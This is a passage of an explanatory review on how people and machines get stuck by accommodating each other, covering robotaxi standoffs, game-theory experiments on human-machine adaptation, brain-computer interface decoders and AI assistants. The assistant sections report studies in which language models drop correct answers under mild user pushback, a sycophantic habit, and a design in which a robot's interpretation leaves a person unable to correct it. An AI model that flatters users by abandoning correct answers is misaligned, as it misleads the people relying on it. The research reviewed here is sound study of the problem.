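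An operator also watched the robot in real places and took over whenever its planned movement was unsafe or socially inappropriate. The program then learned to prefer the operator's correction. This might teach a robot to stop blocking people, but we couldn't use a count of the corrections to measure how often a robot and a pedestrian waited for each other. The count would include times when the robot was about to hit something, and it might leave out long waits that the operator regarded as sensible caution.

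### Three robotaxis on a narrow street

In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a standoff between three driverless taxis, one each from Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. Little has been written about it. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), posted on 26 October, contains a video and one sentence about the event, which identifies the three cars but not the city.

The fuller account is 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a short Chinese-language news item published on the portal ifeng the following day. It places the standoff in Austin, Texas, on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. A Waymo and a Zoox met head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab was caught up in it too. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward and did not give way. The Cybercab tried to back up to make room, but went back and forth repeatedly without ending the standoff. Neither account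 quotes the companies or explains how the cars eventually got out.

The Chinese headline says that none of the cars would give way, but a Cybercab was reversing to make room. If the person filming was right, one car yielded and another did not, so this was not a case of cars yielding to each other. It was probably a livelock, since at least two of the cars kept moving.

The Cybercab's movements could change that conclusion in two ways. The Waymo may have paused to let the Cybercab through, and the Cybercab may have come forward each time because of that pause. In that case, both cars yielded and then stopped yielding, as in the corridor. Alternatively, the Cybercab may have been behind the Zoox. Backing up would then have made room for the Zoox to reverse, but it wouldn't have helped the Waymo until the Zoox did so. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing the positions of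 all three cars and the order in which they moved.

According to the 凤凰网 item, the cars get stuck because each company's software makes its own decisions and can't negotiate priority with the others. This is plausible, since cars from different companies may follow different rules about who should reverse, but cars from the same company also get stuck with each other.

### Stalls with other causes

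In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* describes a video showing two of them so close that their front ends appear to touch, and the third stopped on its way towards them. Residents couldn't leave their driveways. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*, the cars stayed there until a Waymo employee arrived.

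California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* quotes an AI expert, Banafa, who says that too much caution in a tight space can lead to indecision or minor bumps. That could be how this standoff began, but once two cars have touched, they may stay put because of the contact, even if neither is still trying to let the other go. If a video starts after everyone has stopped, viewers can't tell whether what is keeping the cars there is also what first stopped them.

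The same article describes an earlier case that is closer to deadlock in the strict computer science sense. In November 2024, two Waymos were stuck behind a delivery van. A third, coming the other way, had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van, and a fourth was waiting behind it. Each line of cars occupied road that the other needed, and the third car couldn't back out because the fourth was in its way. Greater willingness to yield wouldn't have helped unless the fourth car had reversed first.

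A week after the reports of the three-way standoff, another Cybercab got stuck in Austin. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on posts by a passenger, Chase Dowling, who wrote that a Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab as another Waymo came up behind. If his account is right, a wrong turn caused the problem, and the Cybercab had no room to accommodate anyone.

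Other stalls don't involve two parties yielding to each other. Motor1 reported that a driver spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos that stood still at a green light. *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (Axios, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The car was there to pick up a passenger, which was a reason to stop apart from yielding.

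Even a company's explanation may not establish what caused a jam. InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Causes Gridlock On Austin Street* covers an earlier jam involving Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. A spokesperson cited heavy traffic and said the cars were designed to be cautious around pedestrians, but footage showed few people near them. The spokesperson also said the cars eventually left on their own, while a witness said Cruise workers had been trying to drive them by remote control. The cars may have been waiting for pedestrians, for each other or for instructions, and a bystander would have trouble telling which.

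The videos also don't show how common such jams are, since cars that pass each other smoothly on a narrow street don't make the news. Waymo's safety figures, which Alvarez cites, cover 271 million miles of driving. A handful of clips from that much driving could mean that standoffs are very rare, or that most end within seconds and nobody films them.

### Making the cars less hesitant

In a 2009 test, a Google driverless car couldn't get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, while they kept inching forward. Google later programmed its cars to creep forward a little if other drivers didn't let them take their turn. This shows the other drivers that the car intends to go and leaves them time to respond.

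Tesla tried a feature that let some of its cars roll slowly through four-way stops. In 2022, after discussions with the American road safety regulator, it recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable the feature, because failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash. The feature was meant to work only when the car detected no relevant traffic nearby, so it would have saved time at empty junctions but would not have helped two cars decide who goes first.

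In 2025, Waymo said it had been making its cars more assertive. This should help when a driver is waiting for the car to either go or yield. But if every company does the same, two assertive cars could both try to enter a narrow street. People also disagree about whether cars should be assertive towards pedestrians or always yield to them.

Brown proposes making it easier to tell what a car is about to do. He and his colleagues identified five elements of movement that drivers use to communicate: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers can combine these to offer someone else the chance to go first, or to accept such an offer. For example, a car could yield by stopping well short of the junction and staying there, which leaves an obvious gap. To take its turn, it could stop at the line and then pull away promptly. The proposal is based on watching traffic, but it is consistent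 with Hetherington and colleagues' finding that people understood a robot better when it backed up than when it only stopped.

The law may affect which mistakes companies try hardest to avoid. Motor1 explains that California police could pull over a driverless car but had nobody to ticket. Under a state law due to take effect in the summer of 2026, officers can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report the incident to the state's motor vehicle department within 72 hours, or 24 hours if it is serious. The department can use these reports when deciding whether to revoke a company's permit. A manufacturer could receive a notice if its car pulls out when it shouldn't, but probably not if the car hesitates for 11 seconds beside a family at the kerb.

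## Experiments in which a person and a machine both keep adapting

A pedestrian who gets stuck in front of a delivery robot may never meet it again, but someone who works beside a robot every day can learn its habits, and the robot's program can learn theirs. That should make clashes rarer, but what each side learns can go out of date because the other is also learning.

Suppose Alice and a robot are building matching towers. Each adds one block per round, and neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen. If Alice starts with red and the robot with blue, and each then copies the other's last choice, they swap colours every round and never match.

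### Settling with or without a leader

Two sides that keep adapting can also settle down, and game theory offers predictions about where. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its action alone. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses the action that will suit it best once the follower has responded, and the follower chooses its own best response to that action.

For example, Alice has a smart speaker that matches its volume to her voice. She likes to talk quietly but would prefer the speaker to be louder. If she thinks of its volume as fixed, she has no reason to raise her voice, so both stay quiet, which is a Nash equilibrium. If she notices that the speaker follows her, she can lead by talking a little louder than she would like, and she is better off because the speaker gets louder too.

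### A game with a hidden partner

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested these predictions in three online experiments, each with a different group of 20 people. Participants moved a cursor left or right to try to keep a bar as small as possible. The bar's height also depended on a number that the machine chose and participants couldn't see.

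Let *h* be the cursor's position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and let *m* be the machine's number. A taller bar meant a higher cost for the person, which was

½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − ⅓*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125.

The machine's cost was

½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*.

The machine's best response is always to copy the cursor, so *m* = *h*. The person's best response is *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15. Both conditions hold only at *h* = *m* = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. But if the machine always copies the cursor, the person does better by moving to 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading. The costs in the table follow from the two formulas.

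| Outcome | Cursor | Machine's number | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts the other's reactions | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| The machine's ideal | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The game tests whether a person and a machine that keep adjusting to each other settle down at all. It doesn't test courtesy, because neither side was trying to help the other.

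### How the machine's speed changed the outcome

In the first experiment, the machine moved its number a fraction of the way towards the cursor 60 times a second. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven fractions, from 0 to 1, in 40-second trials. A fraction of 0.003 closes half the gap in about four seconds, and 0.3 does so in about 0.03 seconds. The program switched left and right at random between trials so that people couldn't memorise a good position.

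People ended up near the Nash equilibrium when the machine was slowest and near the Stackelberg equilibrium, at a lower cost to themselves, when it was fastest. The machine's speed can affect whether a move immediately raises or lowers a person's cost. For example, Alice might move the cursor from −0.2 to 0 while the machine's number is at −0.2. If the machine is slow and hasn't reacted yet, her cost rises from 0.144 to 0.164, so she will probably move back. If it is fast and follows her at once, her cost falls to 0.096, so she has a reason to keep going.

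Chasnov and colleagues point out that speed alone would not have changed the outcome if people, like the machine, had made small improvements while treating the other's action as fixed. People seem to have judged each move by the bar's height after the machine had responded. They could lead the machine without understanding it or even thinking of it as a partner.

At the slowest setting, the fraction was zero and the machine stayed at −0.2. That trial shows that people can find the best response to a fixed number, but not that two sides will find the Nash equilibrium when both are adapting.

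### When more information led people astray

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, extended the game to two dimensions and tested two ways of showing people their cost. Thirty participants saw a circle that shrank as their cost fell. Another 30 saw a grid of dots around the cursor, shaded to show what their cost would be at each nearby position. The experiment used five adaptation rates, and each trial lasted 25 seconds.

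A faster AI again moved people from near the Nash equilibrium to near the Stackelberg equilibrium. But people with the grid, who had more information, generally ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium than those with the circle, and at an intermediate rate their cost was higher.

The grid was accurate only for the AI's current action. It showed people which position would be best if the AI stayed where it was, which is how a player reasons at a Nash equilibrium. People with only the circle had to move to see what happened, so they also learned how the AI responded. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the grid when the AI was slow, because the colours then changed as expected, and paid more attention to the cursor's colour when the AI was fast.

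The display may not account for the whole difference. The program recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the grid. If the AI updated once per sample, as the published algorithm indicates, it adapted two and a half times more slowly with the grid at the same nominal rate. At a rate of 0.001, the AI would have taken about 12 seconds to close half a gap with the circle and about 29 seconds, longer than the trial, with the grid. A slower AI would have moved people towards the Nash equilibrium even without a change of display.

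Isa and colleagues also simulated a person who tries a small move in each direction, lets the AI respond ten times and then compares the costs. This routine reproduced the shift between the two equilibria, even when the simulated person controlled 64 numbers and the AI controlled 128. The result fits the idea that people lead by trial and error.

### What the machine gained by modelling the person

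In Chasnov and colleagues' second experiment, the machine estimated how the person would react to it. It set its output by multiplying the cursor's position by a number, *L*, and added a small constant in every other trial. It compared where the person settled with and without the constant to calculate how far they moved for each one-unit change in its output. It then calculated the best *L* for a person who reacted that way and repeated the process.

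The machine began by assuming that people wouldn't react to it, which made the best *L* equal to 1. If people respond as the formulas predict, they move 0.2 in the opposite direction for every 1 that the machine moves, which raises the best *L* to about 1.17. People then react differently to the new rule, so the machine estimates their reaction again, and *L* goes to 1.26, 1.30 and eventually about 1.35. Each change is smaller than the last and in the same direction, so the two sides approach a resting point without overshooting it.

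The machines' estimates in the experiment were close to these predictions. By the tenth round, their rules had moved significantly towards the resting point, but people's cursor positions had not clearly moved. Modelling the person had left the machine worse off and the person better off. Each time, the machine had chosen the best rule for the person's existing habits without allowing for how the new rule would change them.

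The third experiment took account of that. The machine tried two slightly different values of *L* in successive trials, compared its own cost in each, and moved *L* toward the value with the lower cost. This required no information about what the person wanted. In theory, *L* should settle at 5/11, because the person's best position is then exactly 0, where the machine's cost is lowest. After ten rounds, *L* hadn't quite reached that value, but the machine's cost was no longer distinguishable from the lowest possible. The person's predicted cost at *L* = 5/11 is 0.096, a fifth higher than when they lead.

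People responded sensibly to the bar throughout and still ended up at the outcome the machine was steering toward. Having one side lead can prevent oscillation, but the result depends heavily on which side leads. Chasnov and colleagues warn that machines whose goals conflict with people's may need limits on how they adapt. In principle, a person could work out what the machine was doing and adjust for it, the machine could adjust in turn, and so on without end, like the orders of theory of mind in the corridor. The researchers saw no sign of this in practice.

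### Why people and machines mostly settled

None of these experiments produced the endless oscillation that two identical robots can fall into, which counts against the idea that mutual adaptation usually leads to it. People had no training, couldn't see the machine's actions and had less than a minute per trial, yet they ended up close to the outcome the theory predicted.

In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play games through movement and effort. One game was based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. The pairs mostly settled at Nash equilibria, while people who played both roles themselves, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions. The pairs' problem was therefore mainly that they settled on a poor outcome, not that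 they oscillated.

The bar game also settles easily. Suppose the machine's number is 0.3 too high. The person's best response is then 0.1 too high, the machine copies that, and the person's next response is 0.03 too high. Every exchange cuts the error to a third. By contrast, if two friends each switch fully to the other's walking pace, the difference between their paces never shrinks. Chasnov and colleagues had chosen cost functions that met certain conditions for stability, so their results show that people don't add much oscillation to a game that is already stable, but not what people would do in an unstable one.

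The main results are also medians, which could hide some oscillation. A participant who kept moving the cursor between 0.1 and 0.3 could still have a median position of 0.2.

In *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden explain why there is no general guarantee. If only one side learns and it settles, it has found a solution that small changes can't improve. This doesn't necessarily hold when several sides learn and each one's results depend on the others. In the third experiment, the machine kept its rule fixed during each trial, so only the person was adapting within a trial.

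### Interfaces that learn their user's signals

A brain-computer interface lets someone control a cursor or another device with their brain activity. Similar interfaces use signals from muscles or body movements. All of them need a *decoder*, a program that translates the signals into movement. Users learn which signals move the cursor where they want it, and many decoders also adapt to the user.

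*Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* (2020) explains that a decoder set up beforehand usually performs worse once people start controlling the cursor with it, and that adjusting it during use improves their reaching. But most methods for doing this need to know where the user is trying to move the cursor, which is simple in a laboratory task with a marked target but much harder when users choose their own goals.

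If the user and the decoder both learn, each may correct the same error in full, so that together they overcorrect and the cursor swings from one side of the target to the other.

*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of brain–machine interfaces for speech, reports that joint adaptation can speed up learning but can also create unstable feedback loops. Another review, *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (2023), cites models in which the user and decoder become unstable if their learning rates are poorly matched. Equal rates are not necessarily well matched, because two equally fast learners can both overcorrect.

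*Neural Plasticity* reports that completely retraining a decoder every day disrupts people's learning. This is the best-documented harm from changing a decoder too much, and it is more mundane than oscillation. Alice may learn on Monday which signals move the cursor left, then find on Tuesday that they move it somewhere else, so she has to keep starting again. With decoders that update only occasionally, people develop much the same signs of skill as with decoders that never change, even when the signals drift gradually.

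This seems to conflict with the bar game, where people did best with the fastest machine, but the two machines adapted in different ways. The one in the bar game changed its number quickly but always followed the same rule, which was to copy the cursor, whereas retraining a decoder changes the rule itself. People can learn to use a machine that reacts instantly if its rule stays the same from day to day.

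*Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2015) argues that with the right fixed decoder, only the user has to learn for the pair to reach the best possible performance. Fixing the decoder removes the feedback loop between two learners, but somebody has to find the right decoder first, and it may not remain right if the signals drift.

*A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (2021) argues for letting both sides adapt. In its simulations, the same user gained better control when the interface adapted too, and the pair reached a stable equilibrium sooner. A fairly broad range of interface learning rates worked well for a given user, so designers may not need an exact value. However, each simulated user had a fixed learning rate, while a real person might learn quickly on the first day and hardly at all by the tenth.

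### Working out which side has adapted

Madduri and colleagues (2026) had people steer a cursor with signals from their muscles while the decoder also learned. They found that the decoder's learning rate affected both how well people performed and how they appeared to behave. Amy Orsborn, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department that engineers had previously designed such interfaces without a principled method.

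Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, accepts that the experiment measured how the person and decoder behaved together, but argues that it couldn't isolate the person's behavior. The researchers estimated each user's habits from how their muscle signals related to the situation on the screen. When the decoder changes, users face different situations, so the estimate can change even if their habits don't.

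For example, suppose Alice always exerts one unit of effort per centimetre between the cursor and the target, up to a maximum of 5 units. With a bad decoder, the cursor is usually 10 centimetres away, so she appears to exert half a unit per centimetre. With a better one, it is usually within 5 centimetres, so she appears to exert a whole unit per centimetre. She is following the same rule as before, but her response appears to have doubled. Waggoner also proves that a user whose habits keep changing can produce the same estimates as one whose habits never change.

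Researchers can detect oscillation because they can see the cursor swing, but they can't tell whether the decoder or the user is overcorrecting, which makes it harder to choose a fix. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder. The feedback loop couldn't have produced the user's responses to these changes, so those responses would help show what the user was contributing.

### Sharing a physical task

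A person and a robot that act on the same object can sense each other's efforts directly. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026) tested a robot that helped people control the angle of their wrist. The robot's program continually estimated how the person weighed accuracy against effort and adjusted the assistance to match. Twenty people did ten trials, half of them with the robot's help. For a typical participant, the estimate levelled off after about 20 seconds, and people and the robot coordinated better over successive trials.

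It probably helped that both partners had the same goal and could immediately feel when the other pushed. Two people carrying a table through a doorway may disagree about which way to turn it. If both give in at the same moment, they are still pulling in different directions. A robot in this position needs to know whether its partner is likely to give in.

Stefanos Nikolaidis and his colleagues have built robots that take into account how people adapt to them. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) starts from the observation that people often misunderstand what a robot can do. As they work with it, they adapt partly, changing some of what they do without copying the robot. The robot uses a model of this process to decide when to take an action that shows the person what it can do.

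*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) lists two other studies by Nikolaidis's group, a table-carrying study with 69 people and another study with 170. Both used a *bounded-memory* model, in which people decide whether to go along with the robot based only on its recent actions. The studies considered trust as well as performance. A robot that always insists on its own way may get the table through faster but annoy its partner, though it can never show them a better way if it always gives in.

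A simplified calculation shows how such an estimate can work. Suppose half of all people are flexible and switch to the robot's way 80 per cent of the time when it persists, while the other half are inflexible and switch only 10 per cent of the time. If the robot persists and Alice switches, the chance that she is flexible rises from 50 to 89 per cent, so the robot can keep leading. If Bob hasn't switched after two attempts, the chance that he is inflexible is 95 per cent, and the robot should switch to his way.

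The estimate breaks the tie by determining which side leads, and the result can differ from person to person. It works less well if the person is running the same test. Bob may also persist twice to see whether the robot is flexible, conclude that it isn't, and give in just as the robot does. Mu and colleagues' adaptive language-model agents got stuck in a similar way when they were paired with copies of themselves.

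### Partners who keep changing

People differ in how they respond to a robot's last choice, as well as in how readily they give in. Some copy the choice, some avoid it and some ignore it. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, built a program called RILI that tries to identify which kind of partner it has. It uses only the robot's own movements and rewards from the last four rounds to infer the rule the partner seems to be following and predict their next choice. It can then steer the partner towards choices that suit the robot.

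In simulation, the robot had to guess where on a circle its partner was hiding. The partner moved between rounds according to a rule, and sometimes switched to another rule. When the chance of a switch was 1 or 5 per cent per round, RILI did nearly as well as a program that was given the partner's location. RILI did worse as switches became more frequent, but it still beat the alternatives at 20 per cent.

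The four-round record explains much of the decline. With a 1 per cent chance of a switch, the partner keeps the same rule through those four rounds and into the next about 96 per cent of the time. With a 20 per cent chance, this falls to 41 per cent, so the program's evidence usually mixes two rules or has just gone out of date. A longer record would contain even more old rules, and a shorter one might hold too little evidence to identify any rule.

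These partners switched rules at random times, whatever the robot did. The simulation therefore shows how hard it is to follow a changing partner, but not whether the robot's learning would make a person change more often. That second effect could turn slow learning into oscillation.

Parekh and Losey also tested RILI with 22 people, who played a version of the hiding game, over 15,000 rounds in all. RILI caught them 37 per cent more often than LILI did, an earlier program that assumes everyone reacts by the same rule. The participants were trying to get away, so this is evidence of good prediction but not of successful accommodation.

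The second test was closer to cooperation. Eleven people each chose one of five coloured blocks per round, and a robot arm tried to pick the same colour without being told their choice. Both programs had practised for 10,000 rounds with simulated partners who copied the robot, avoided its last choice or ignored it. In 30 rounds with each person, RILI matched more blocks than LILI for 10 of the 11 people. The researchers had asked participants to stick to one pattern, which made them easier to predict than people free to change their minds.

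LILI had largely stopped adapting. It picked the middle block 87 per cent of the time, which kept it fairly close to the person's choice. This worked poorly with most participants, but two of them chose to help by copying the robot's last pick. Because LILI rarely left the middle, they soon joined it there, and it got its best scores. If LILI had also been copying them, robot and person could have kept swapping choices. RILI did even better with the same two people.

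## AI assistants that infer what a user wants

A user and an AI assistant might also get in each other's way by being accommodating. The argument that they could has three premises:

1. The assistant infers what the user wants from the way they word a request, as well as from the request itself.
2. The user words requests to suit what the assistant seems willing to do.
3. Each mistakes the other's accommodation for a preference.

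If all these conditions hold, the user's messages gradually come to reflect the assistant's earlier replies more than the user's own wishes. The assistant then treats those messages as evidence of what the user wants.

### An invented example

Suppose Alice is choosing a heat pump and wants answers of about 800 words. The assistant tends to write a little less than people seem to ask for, in case they don't want to read much.

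1. Alice asks for a full comparison of two heat pumps. Her message is short, so the assistant infers that she is in a hurry and writes 640 words.
2. Alice takes this as a sign that the assistant is reluctant to go into detail. She asks for just the main points about running costs and gets 544 words.
3. The assistant now has what looks like evidence that she prefers brief answers. She asks for a short note about noise and gets 486 words.
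4. She asks for a quick word about installation and gets 452 words.

Alice ends up with little more than half the detail she wanted, and the assistant misses its own objective, which was to satisfy her.

After the first turn, Alice asks for a quarter of the length she wants plus three quarters of the length she last received. The assistant then writes a fifth less than she asks for. If both continue, the answers level off at 400 words. The table shows where they level off if one or both stop making these adjustments.

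| | Assistant writes what she asks for | Assistant writes a fifth less |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice asks for what she wants** | 800 words | 640 words |
| **Alice adapts to the last reply** | 800 words | 400 words |

Alice's habit does no harm by itself. She loses 160 words from the assistant's habit alone and 400 from the two together. This mutual-yielding failure is a drift rather than an oscillation or a deadlock. Alice may never notice it, because she never sees the longer answers she could have had.

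No experiment has yet measured this whole loop with real users, so the case for it rests on evidence about its parts.

### Guessing instead of asking

Assistants guess what a user wants, and they can be slow to abandon a wrong guess. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen language models on tasks such as writing a program or a database query. The models averaged 90 per cent when they received the whole instruction at once, but 65 per cent when a simulated user revealed at most one piece of it per message. When the instruction came in pieces, the models filled the gaps with assumptions, proposed complete solutions too early, and then relied too heavily on those attempts.

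Newer models may do better than these 2025 models. The simulated user also never gave up or settled for less, so the experiment shows the harm an assistant's guesses can do when the user doesn't accommodate it at all.

An assistant could ask instead of guessing. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test with ambiguous programming requests, nearly all models asked fewer questions than the task required. Letting them reason before they answered didn't make them ask more. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than most, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities.

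Models can ask too many questions or too few. *LHAW* (2026) tested models on long tasks with missing details and used another language model to judge their questions. Among trials in which a model asked at least one question, the judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too many in 38 per cent of its trials and Gemini models asked too few in 31 per cent of theirs. Across all the models, the judge found too few questions in 26 per cent of these trials, and in 48 per cent of those where the model went on to fail the task.

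Telling a model to ask clarifying questions isn't enough to make it ask them well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that unnecessary questions can waste a user's effort without improving the result. A user who has to answer five questions before getting any help might also start asking for simpler things, though the study didn't test that.

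### Changing an answer under mild pressure

When Alice asks "Are you sure?", she may only want to know how confident the assistant is. If the assistant infers that she wants a different answer, it may abandon a good one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which that question alone made ten models change 46 per cent of their answers on average.

More recent measurements vary greatly between models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model judged whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong, and then received one line of pushback. The researchers also replayed each conversation without that line, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. The table shows how many percentage points the pushback added to the reversal rate for four of the models.

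| Model | User holds the opposite opinion, fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 didn't give way at all. The models that gave way most to an opinion were not the ones that gave way most to a dispute, so a single score for "giving in" would be misleading. Pressure had much more effect on questions that a model already answered inconsistently. On ten such questions, the opposite opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's reversal rate by 92 points.

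Changing an answer is not always giving in, though. Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems with known answers. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it dropped wrong answers far more readily than correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped correct answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite opinion, and it mostly changed its answer without showing any work.

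Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the effect also depends on how much a model can write before it settles on an answer. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user then disagreed without giving a reason. When one model, Qwen3-4B, could write only about a paragraph, it abandoned 8 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12 per cent of its wrong ones. When it could write about ten times as much, it abandoned 14 per cent and corrected 43 per cent.

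If a model abandons a share *k* of its correct answers and mends a share *c* of its wrong ones, pushback improves its accuracy as long as the share it got right at first is below

*c*/(*c* + *k*).

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this is 76 per cent. Its answers were 66 per cent correct before the pushback, which raised its accuracy by nearly 6 points. A model that is usually right has more correct answers that it could abandon when asked the same question.

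In all these tests, the pushback came from a script, so only the assistant could yield. For both to yield, the user would have to accept the new answer against their own judgement. For example, Alice might believe the assistant's correct answer but ask "Are you sure?" to check. The assistant might then switch to a wrong answer to please her, and she might accept it because she assumes the assistant had found a mistake.

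### Whether users adapt to assistants

The evidence that users adapt is weaker. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 messages that people sent to ChatGPT in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from spelling out the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. The researchers suggest that users have learned how much the system can work out. Leaving the action unstated gives the assistant more to guess, though it isn't the same as asking for less.

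Such a change in the average message doesn't show that any one person changed, because different people may have written the later messages. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed individual users over time and found that their habits barely changed. Heavy users wrote differently from light users even in their early conversations. Among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, messages became only 6 to 10 per cent more complex.

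People don't seem to copy an assistant's style much, at least in short tasks. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared communication styles in the same chatbot and found little sign that users became friendlier, more direct or more long-winded to match. The study leaves open whether they would adapt more in longer conversations.

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) comes closest to describing the whole loop. It proposes that a chatbot with a memory adapts to what a user accepts or rephrases, while the user learns which phrasings work and adopts the chatbot's way of talking. Over time, the two build routines together and the range of what they do narrows. This plausibly explains how Alice's answers could shrink, but it is a theory. Measurements so far suggest that most users adapt much less than she does in the example.

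### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a machine that has to work out a person's goal while helping with it. The person and the machine share a payoff, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises them as it watches the person act. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a version in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

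*AssistanceZero* (2025) gives an example based on the building game Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a person build a house without having seen the plan. A standard learning method could easily build a house from a known plan, but struggled to help when it had to infer the plan. The paper nonetheless showed that such games can be solved at this scale.

In an assistance game, the person and the machine share the same payoff, so neither can gain at the other's expense. They can still fail if the machine misinterprets the person's actions, for example by mistaking an ordinary action for a deliberate message.

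### Acting or teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether a robot should assume that a person is simply pursuing a goal or is choosing actions to teach the robot what the goal is. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who is only trying to get there is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who wants to teach the robot that it's allowed will always take the grass.

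Suppose the robot initially gives grass a 50 per cent chance of being allowed and then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is merely walking, the chance falls to one in three. If it assumes the person is teaching, the chance falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if they could. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching therefore becomes certain on weak evidence. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is merely walking learns less than it could have, but it still correctly concludes that grass is probably not allowed.

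Milli and Dragan prove that the overconfident mistake is never the better one on average, in any game where the two share a payoff. The proof compares four pairings, each at least as good as the one after it:

1. A teacher does best with a robot that expects teaching, since that robot's strategy is the best response to a teacher.
2. The same teacher with a robot that expects ordinary action can do no better than that.
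3. An ordinary actor with a robot that expects ordinary action can do no better still, because the teacher chose actions to suit exactly this robot.
4. An ordinary actor with a robot that expects teaching comes last, because the other robot's strategy is the best response to an ordinary actor.

They then tested the idea on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. In half of the conditions, people earned points only for their own moves, while in the other half they were also teaching, and earned the points of a learner who would watch them. As the proof predicts, a robot that expected teaching was less accurate at inferring how many points the tiles lost when people were not teaching than a robot that didn't expect teaching was when they were.

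More surprisingly, the robot that expected teaching did no better even when people were trying to teach. One reason is that not everyone teaches the way the model assumes. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of people in the teaching condition. When the researchers simulated that mix of people, the robot's accuracy dropped to 90 per cent, which explains only part of its poor result with real people.

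This is a reason for an assistant to treat wording as weak evidence of what a user wants. Alice may write "a quick comparison" out of habit, but an assistant that assumes she chose every word to instruct it will conclude that she doesn't want detail, because she would have asked for it. However, tile colours are much simpler than a conversation, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how an assistant should interpret her.

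### When a cautious interpretation ignores the user

Expecting ordinary action has a drawback too. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case in which it leaves the person unable to correct the robot. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first. One possible design needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

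Suppose the robot gives the side-only design a probability *b*, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted that design would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the mixed design would do it half the time. A robot that expects ordinary action therefore raises the probability to

2*b*/(1 + *b*).

If *b* was 20 per cent, it is now about 33 per cent, so the robot still assigns the mixed design a higher probability and puts its own block on top. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have assigned the mixed design a probability of 100 per cent. Either way, the person can't get the side-only design.

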